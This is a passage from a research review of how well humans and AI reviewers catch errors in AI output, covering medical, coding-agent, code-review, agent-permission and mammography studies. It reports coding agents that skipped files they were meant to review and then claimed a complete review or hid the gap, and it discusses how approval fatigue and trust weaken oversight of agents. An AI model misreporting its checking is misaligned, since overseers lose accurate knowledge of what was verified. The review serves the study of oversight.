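The readers also disagreed with many correct suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right in 28 of the 40 cases (70%). On average, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced readers about 71%. Review by the inexperienced readers was worse than no review, and review by the very experienced readers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, because they introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected.

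Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how the radiologists would have done unaided on the same cases. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the system. Because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the study also does not show what happens when errors are rare.

Recent experiments have tested whether doctors can resist wrong advice from language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, covers a randomized trial in which a model's errors misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, each of whom had at least 20 hours of such training. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians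 scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

The flawed group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If the physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the other group, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. That score would mean they still got much of the diagnostic work right despite flawed advice, although it doesn't measure how often they caught the errors. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show how flawed a model must be before doctors would do better without it. The trial's 50% error rate is also much higher than that of any model a hospital would knowingly use. Sánchez classes evidence from single studies, or from trials that lack a needed comparison group, as a signal rather than a demonstration.

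*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the baseline. It also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which is possible only if accuracy started at 10% or less, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. Missing advice can also mislead. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI failed to flag a cancer.

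Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In another randomized trial in Sánchez's review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but deferring to it would not have been a mistake here, because physicians who copied its answers would have scored higher than those who used their own judgement. Assessing a reviewer therefore requires measuring both how often they accept wrong output and how often they reject right output, and most of the medical experiments measure only the first well.

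### Overseeing a coding agent

Tests stop some of an agent's bad code before a person reads it, so the reviewer mostly has to catch the errors that pass. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with planted errors of this kind, in which 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two more. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

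The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, a catch rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They were about equally confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence barely predicted whether the code was right.

Few of the misses came from people who made no effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. Most of the failures came later:

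| What went wrong | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example did not reveal the error, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero, but the participant had to think of that test. In the interviews after the study, one participant, speaking generally about the available checks, said that when the tests and the required check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

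Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This fits the search models, in which longer searches find more, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

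People seem to check better when they have reason to expect errors. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They chose more relevant extra checks and interpreted the results better, though they did not try extra checks more often. One participant described suspecting a trap after learning about a failure. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

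The other result is that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, which would fit Parasuraman and colleagues' finding about steady machines. But the second group had only six people, and the overall catch rate was almost the same before and after the visible failure, at 39% and 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

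The tasks were short, and some participants thought the stakes were low. The 39% figure also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of those in the billing task and only 8% in another. Half of the solutions that initially passed the automatic checks were wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer of a good agent would see. People who missed so many errors when errors were common could well miss a larger share when they are rare, but the experiment didn't test this because it kept the agent's reliability the same for everyone.

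### AI systems as reviewers

An experimenter can set the error rate more easily when the reviewer is an AI. *Counting the Bandages*, which also contains Lijo's model of how long to check, reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts of a short brief with nine figures from three companies' accounts. Each draft was either correct or had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong.

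In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer made lookups for every draft and caught every error. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts. Nine of the 12 errors escaped, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure and the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. Using the stated time values for lookups and errors, the reviewer spent an average of 21 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the escaped errors caused an average of 135 minutes of damage per draft.

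The reviewer still recognised errors as well as before, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Warning it to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it called the rate unverified but checked nothing. Across all 40, 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error.

In a separate test of 120 reviews, Lijo varied the error rate and always stated it honestly. In 96% of the reviews, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that checking will fall off gradually as errors become rarer. The reviewer always checked every line when 10% or more of the drafts were wrong, but checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews where 2% were wrong.

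This behaviour could make a better AI less safe. At an error rate of 10%, every draft got a full check and no errors escaped. If the rate fell to 2% and three-quarters of the drafts went unread, about 1.5% of all drafts would go out with an error. This is a projection, because none of the drafts in the 2% condition contained an error. The reviewer was following its instructions sensibly, since at 2% a full check took 27 minutes and prevented an expected loss of only 12. The extra errors would come from how the instructions weighed checking time against escaped errors, and a company that assigned a larger loss to an escaped error should get more checking.

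The experiment involved one reviewer model and one kind of document, and provides no direct evidence about people. Most human reviewers have no exact price list, and they might keep checking out of habit or stop out of boredom. When the instructions contained no information about the drafting model, the AI reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts, none of which had an error, but a person would be unlikely to keep that up for long.

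Other tests suggest that AI checkers, like the programmers, handle visible failures better than plausible errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment that planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In another study it cites, coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A company that relies on an AI's account of its own checking could therefore catch far fewer errors than it thinks.

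The paper's own analysis covers 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. The analysis left out successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence well, and an AI classified the runs without a human check. Even so, the result resembles the cases in which programmers produced evidence of a defect and did not recognise it, which suggests that a checker may miss an error even when shown the right information.

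### Experiments that vary the machine's reliability

To test whether people check AI less well as it improves, an experimenter has to give similar people machines with different error rates and plant errors that are similarly hard to catch. Dratsch and colleagues and Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the error rate. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with perfect advice, which contains no errors to catch. These studies are good evidence that human review can be weak, but they do not test whether it gets weaker as the machine improves.

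The search experiments give the clearest evidence of a falling catch rate because they vary the error rate over a wide range and keep the targets the same. But the searchers had no AI whose reputation they could rely on. Parasuraman and colleagues varied a machine's reliability, though their main finding is about whether that reliability stays constant. Lijo's test with honestly stated error rates varies an AI's reliability directly, but the reviewer is also an AI.

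The closest test with people is the field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, and randomly gave some recommendations from a better or a worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, followed its recommendations more readily, and judged the résumés less accurately than those with the worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. The result supports the degradation claim directly and suggests that a better AI can worsen the final result. But it is one experiment in one profession, the recruiters worked on a single batch of résumés, and a poor hiring recommendation is a different kind of error from a fault in software.

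The recruiter and search experiments differ in whether more errors got through, possibly because the improvements differed in size. In the search experiment, targets became fifty times rarer, which outweighed a fourfold rise in the miss rate. The recruiters' two AIs differed much less in accuracy, so a modest decline in the recruiters' care could cancel the gain. If so, the risk is greatest when an AI improves just enough for people to trust it.

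No comparable experiment has tested people reviewing the work of a modern agent that rarely makes errors, and the time required helps to explain this. Dissanayake and colleagues obtained their 71 silent defects from 216 tasks. If only 1% of tasks had contained one, they would have needed about 7,100 tasks, or more than 700 hours of work at six minutes each. Psychologists can run thousands of visual search trials because each takes only seconds.

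## Field data on code review

Software companies record every change to their code and every review of it, so researchers can study people checking AI work on a large scale. The records show how long reviews take and how many comments reviewers leave, but rarely how many errors got through.

A pull request shows the code changes that an engineer or an agent proposes. A colleague comments on them, asks for revisions or approves them, and approved changes join the shared code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) write in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that, besides catching defects, review encourages authors to keep their standards up, makes code easier to read and brings out alternative designs. A reviewer may therefore leave many comments without having caught a bug.

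Errors that depend on the rest of the system are harder to catch, because the reviewer mainly sees the changed lines. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publication LeadDev, reported by Kerner, only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do. Reviewers also miss many errors that pass automatic tests, as the programmers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

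### Software firms before and after coding agents

The best evidence on what happens to code review when a company adopts coding agents comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work, and include code changes and reviews from GitHub, tasks from the tracking program Jira, calendar entries, staff records and each firm's use of AI coding tools.

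Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that have adopted agents with firms that have not yet done so. This helps separate the effect of the agents from other changes in the industry, which a simple before-and-after comparison would mix together. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while firms that have not yet adopted them go from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, or 30 pull requests a month. Chen and Stratton make the same comparison for firms that adopted at other times and combine the results.

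The method works only if the adopting firms would have changed in the same way as the other firms had they not adopted agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' growth. The estimates would be wrong if firms tended to change their review rules or start bigger projects when they adopted agents. The estimates also average over all of a firm's engineers, including those who never use the agents, so the effect on actual users is probably larger.

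The study exists in several versions with different samples. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the results of the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. The November estimates for coding agents are:

| Outcome | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
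| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Review labour grew only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each pull request got about 6% more review labour. Because the pull requests also got longer, review labour per line of code hardly changed. These ratios are rough, since they combine separate estimates. They suggest that firms moved freed time into review, as the focus effect requires, but almost all of that time went to reviewing the extra code.

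The 58.5% increase in the length of reviews does not necessarily contradict this, because much of it is probably waiting, for example while an author revises the code. If the increase were all hours of work, total review labour would have more than doubled, given the larger number of pull requests. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of code updates needed revisions after firms adopted agents.

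Waits can lengthen even when reviewers are keeping up, because waits grow steeply as a team approaches full capacity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, if reviewers went from being busy 75% of the time to about 83%, and nothing else changed, the wait would grow by 60%.

Much of the extra code did not become finished work. In the November figures, pull requests per finished task rose by about 19%. The August version found no significant increase in finished tasks and ruled out one larger than 12%, which is below November's estimate of 13.7%. The later sample includes five more months of data and a different set of firms, and the agents may have improved. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code. The August version also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have made a count of them misleading.

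Hiring may not shorten the queue quickly. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new employee takes time to learn it. By November, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that the second figure will tempt companies to speed up review by weakening it. Approval times would fall whether a company approved more changes automatically or gave reviewers better tools that helped them understand the code faster.

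Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find a similar gap between code and finished software. They matched data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI tool use. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and software releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. The gap alone does not show that review is the main bottleneck, because people also plan the work, test it and decide when to release it. The consultancy Bain, cited by Dubach, estimated that writing and testing code makes up only 25–35% of the software lifecycle.

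Chen and Stratton's measurements of waiting time show that review is a throughput constraint. Whether review is also the safety constraint depends mostly on how one interprets the bug reports.

### Bug reports as a measure of harm

If pull requests per developer rose by about 35.7% and bug reports per developer stayed level, then bug reports per pull request fell by about 26%. Chen and Stratton's model implies that agents lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. If the error rate q rose and no more errors got through, reviewers must have caught a larger share of them. Woodruff reasons similarly. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew a claim made days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without proper review.

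The reasoning is plausible, but some of the extra pull requests may have been abandoned, and others may have corrected earlier ones, so the amount of new code in use may have grown by less than 35.7%. Bug reports per finished task fell by only about 12%. "No significant change" is also consistent with a range of effects, including some increase in bugs.

The agents seem to have made errors more common, and Lijo's model predicts that reviewers will check more closely when that happens. So even if reviewers did catch a larger share of errors, this would not count against the degradation claim. Testing that claim would require comparing firms whose agents make many errors with firms whose agents make few. Jellyfish's data might allow this if researchers could measure the agents' quality.

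The number of bug reports is also a poor measure of harm, because a misaligned button and a leak of customers' data can each produce one report. Woodruff notes that the study has no data on outages or other incidents. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed did describe outages caused by AI-generated code. After those outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. If a few changes cause most of the harm, total harm could rise while the number of bug reports stays level.

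Engineers may also be reporting fewer of the bugs they find. Someone with a coding agent can have it fix a small bug immediately instead of filing a report, and an engineer with a long review queue may not bother to file one. Either habit would hide an increase in bugs.

Some harm takes a long time to appear. A security flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody fully understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it. The data end in August 2026, so firms that adopted agents that year had only months to discover such problems.

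The firms may not be typical either. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the study, suggested that many companies were cautiously using AI for lower-risk work such as maintenance. If so, the bug data are weak evidence of what would happen if agents wrote the most important code. Jellyfish also suggested that companies may need to take more risk to get a return on their AI tools, but it sells a product for measuring that return.

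### Larger changes and longer queues

Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% over a year, and that the average change submitted by a person contained 105.9% more lines of code. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. If both increases apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines for someone to review.

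The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues do not say how far the share fell, and the comparison has no control group, but the decline is consistent with Chen and Stratton's results and with Salesforce's figures. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that Salesforce's code volume grew by about 30%, pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, and reviews took longer.

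Meta responded by letting an automated system approve changes it classifies as low-risk. Production incidents (failures that affect the live service) were one-fiftieth as common among the changes this system reviewed as among others. This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of human review, because the system is designed to select changes unlikely to cause incidents.

A footnote in the paper reports that Meta's experts examined the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean they thought a person would have missed the same errors. If so, these incidents count against the concentration claim. However, the paper does not give the number of incidents or explain how the experts judged them, and the incidents came from changes that looked unusually safe.

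The company also has a model that estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Moving an hour of review from unflagged changes to flagged ones could therefore prevent harm without requiring more time or skill from reviewers. In LeadDev's survey, though, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

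That survey also suggests that people still review most AI-generated code but often understand it only partly. According to Kerner, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all of it before merging it into the shared code. But 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mainly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

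These answers describe an obvious way for the catch rate to fall even when nobody skips a review. But the respondents judged their own understanding, and engineers do not understand every detail of their colleagues' code either. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stands to benefit from the conclusion that human reviewers cannot keep up.

The survey's findings on delays are consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. Since the adoption of AI, review cycles had become slower for 38% of respondents and faster for 25%, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Most of their organisations would not know whether safety had suffered, because only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that escape into the product. More respondents, 30%, said their organisation tracks its AI processing use.

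Some figures suggest that more code now skips review entirely. Nijat's *PR Review Time Is Up 441%* summarises a report on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, in which the median time in review rose more than fivefold and 31% more pull requests were merged without review. If 31% is an increase in the number of such pull requests, it may partly reflect growth in the total, since developers also completed 34% more tasks. The share of work that nobody reviewed might then have hardly changed, although the number of unreviewed errors could still have grown.

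Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing to them. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. This resembles the degradation Bainbridge's argument predicts, but the same changes occurred among 228 developers in repositories without agents. Awan therefore attributes the decline to wider changes in software development.

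AI might still have caused those wider changes. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI to write or review code without leaving a record of it, in which case the comparison would understate AI's effect. In Awan's data, developers who worked with agents wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer, and their testing improved slightly. These results rule out the simple explanation that agents make developers careless in every respect.

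Awan and Chen and Stratton disagree about the direction of change. At the firms in the Jellyfish data, reviews became slower and gathered more comments. The two studies measured different groups of developers. A company's managers can also reassign staff to review when a queue forms, which may not be possible in a project that relies on volunteers.

### Errors in the code and errors that escape

Several sources report that AI-written code contains more errors. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that AI-generated pull requests contain 1.7 times the usual number of issues, and that the bugs are harder to spot because the code looks polished. If that is right, agents both raise q and make the errors harder to catch.

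Such counts measure the errors in code that reaches review, so they aren't evidence of harm on their own. Bug reports measure some of the errors that get past review, and the two can differ widely. If every pull request at a firm came from an agent and had 1.7 times as many errors as before, and there were 35.7% more pull requests, about 2.3 times as many errors would reach review. Reviewers who used to miss 20% of errors would have to miss less than 9% to keep the number of escaped errors level.

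Reviewers are unlikely to have improved that much. At most firms, people still write some of the code, so the real increase in errors is smaller. Many of the issues probably also concern style or maintainability and would never lead a user to report a bug. Or the bugs may have escaped review and nobody has reported them yet. Chen and Stratton's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a study that followed the same pull requests from review to later bug reports could.

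CircleCI, which runs automatic tests for software teams, analysed 28 million workflow runs. According to O'Reilly, activity grew by 59%, but activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7% at the median team. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. More failed builds could mean agents write worse code, but each failure is an error that the tests caught. These figures are therefore better evidence of a delay between writing and releasing code than of a decline in safety.

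### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents create a second kind of review when they ask the user for permission to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

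A high approval rate does not show whether reviewers read the requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of requests, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

The approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate if the share of dangerous requests is known. Users refuse 3% of requests, so the dangerous commands they catch can make up at most 3% of all requests. If 10% of requests were dangerous, users would be catching at most 30% of them. If 0.1% were dangerous, users could be catching any share of them, from none to all.

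An automated reviewer can have an equally high approval rate. OpenAI reports that the reviewing agent in its coding tool Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet still stops many actions that people would want stopped. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic, so the share of requests that users refuse seems to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved and made fewer requests that deserved refusal. The mix of users and tasks may also have changed.

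The rate also leaves out actions that users have approved in advance. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of Codex users on its own staff allow every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, this permission covers almost anything an agent might do. The agent then runs these commands without asking for approval, so many of its riskiest actions may never appear in the approval figures.

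Testing people with commands known to be dangerous gives much better evidence. Hyrax describes such a test, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. A full comparison would also need the false-alarm rates for both the people and the classifier.

The people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that a long run of harmless requests makes people less watchful. But a decline with repetition does not show that people check less when the agent is better. The people who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who stopped sooner. About 83% of dangerous commands got through even early in a session, compared with about 95% later, so keeping people as alert as they were at the start would have prevented only a small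 part of the harm.

The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, and a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else. Still, users who reject so many plans are clearly willing to disagree with the agent.

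These results should not be applied to pull requests. A user often approves or rejects a command in seconds, without seeing what the agent will do next, and an approved command runs at once. A pull request shows the whole change, and reviewers can take their time. A company could therefore thoroughly review the code it releases but hardly review what its agents do on engineers' computers while writing it.

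## Field data on clinical decision support and AI image reading

Breast-screening programmes know more than most software companies about the errors that get past their reviewers. A missed cancer often causes symptoms or appears at a later screening, and researchers can then check who read the earlier images and what they decided. Hospitals also log the warnings their prescribing software shows and whether doctors heeded them.

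Figures on ignored drug alerts are poor evidence of how well doctors check an AI's work, because in those cases the program is checking the doctor. It warns of a suspected error in the doctor's drug order, and the doctor can overrule it. By contrast, a radiologist deciding whether to accept an AI's reading of a mammogram is checking for the machine's errors.

### Alerts about a doctor's orders

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, 92,272 drug orders set off 7,098 interaction alerts. Doctors overrode 92% of the alerts, meaning they went ahead with the order (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). At a large hospital in Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and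 Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

A doctor can override an alert and still accept its warning. In 60% of the Saudi overrides, the doctor promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the alert recommended. In another 26%, the doctor noted that the patient had already tolerated the combination. The study did not check whether doctors kept their promises or whether any patients came to harm.

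A high override rate can be correct if most alerts are false, just as a high approval rate for a coding agent's requests can be. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alerts are correct. A doctor who makes no mistakes will override the other 950, or 95%. Suppose also that two doctors each override 92%. One heeds all 50 correct alerts and 30 false ones. The other clicks past alerts without reading them, and happens to heed four correct ones and 76 false ones. The careful doctor acts on every correct alert, while the careless one acts on only 8%. Even so, an audit of the careless doctor's overrides would look reassuring, because 874 of the 920 (95%) would be correct.

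The useful measure is the share of correct alerts that doctors heed, which requires judging the alerts they heeded as well as those they overrode. Nanji and colleagues (2018), cited by Alanazi and colleagues, judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. If that figure applied to the Saudi hospital, doctors would have wrongly overridden about 370 of every 1,000 alerts. They heeded only about 78, so even if all of those were correct, they would have heeded at most 17% of the correct alerts. This estimate combines figures from different hospitals and kinds of alert, and an override that an auditor considers inappropriate often does no harm. But Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with six times the risk of harm from a drug.

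Prescribers in the Alabama data seem to have overridden alerts out of habit. They overrode 98.9% of alerts about mild reactions and 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening ones. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of this. If prescribers had weighed each alert, these rates would probably have differed more, unless nearly all of the alerts in every group were false. Physicians at the hospital also told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it.

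They had good reason, since only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its alerts for this reason. The lower figure is safer because it counts only patients who had received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. For the others, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction. Nobody has yet tested whether prescribers would read the remaining alerts more carefully.

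An alert that helps one doctor can be useless to another. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 20 common alerts to 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists. General practitioners were the most likely to follow the advice, and hospital pharmacists were the most likely to override it. One hospital doctor said that standard anti-nausea drugs set off alerts almost daily and that "we just click past".

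A program can miss so many cases that the doctors' response makes little difference. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false, and it flagged only 33% of sepsis cases, so doctors who acted on every alert would have caught only a third of cases through the alerts. If they heeded half of the true alerts, that share would fall to about 17%, and a perfect response to alerts would still add less than a perfect program.

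Doctors ignore these alerts largely because the alerts are so often wrong, and a more accurate program would give doctors more reason to read them. These findings therefore don't support the claim that people check less as machines improve.

### Breast screening with fewer human readings

In Sweden, Germany and the UK, two people normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. AI can replace one of them, decide which mammograms need two readers, or mark suspicious areas. The most important missed cancers are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Counting them is the closest this field comes to counting escaped errors directly, although some grew after the screening and nobody could have seen them.

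The best test of whether fewer human readings make screening less safe is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial's limit for an acceptable result was 20% more interval cancers with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is within that limit, though a modest increase remains possible.

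According to Sánchez, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, radiologists correctly did not recall 98.5% of healthy women.

The rise in sensitivity overstates the drop in missed cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have appeared before the next screening. Radiologists would probably have found some of them at that screening, and finding those earlier may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

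Other programmes have also found more cancers with AI. The PRAIM study followed about 462,000 women at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The GEMINI study evaluated an AI on 10,889 women in Scotland (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Denmark.

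| Programme | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 without and with AI | Change in recalls | Change in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | Randomised | 5.0 and 6.4 | +8% (not significant) | −44% |
| Germany (PRAIM) | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 5.7 and 6.7 | −2.5% (not significant) | No readings removed |
| Denmark | Before and after AI | 7.0 and 8.2 | −20.5% | −33.5% |
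| Scotland (GEMINI) | Partly simulated | 9.7 and 10.7 | −0.8% | Up to −31% |

The extra cancers varied in how dangerous they were. In Germany, about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. In Sweden, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for the early form.

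The workload figures reflect how each programme used its AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the operator determines how much work is saved by choosing which mammograms get fewer readings.

In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists did little more than half as many readings, and the best estimate is that fewer cancers were missed. This is evidence against the idea that the number of human readings limits safety. However, the trial replaced human readings with AI ones rather than simply removing them. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result does not show that screening would be as safe with no human reader.

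### Mammograms that the AI has called normal

The German study can be used to estimate how much the last human reading adds. The AI labelled 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They found 20 cancers, or 1.2% of all cancers found in the AI group, and recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer. Among the group's other mammograms, they recalled about six women per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, the AI group would still have had a 16.7% higher detection rate than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

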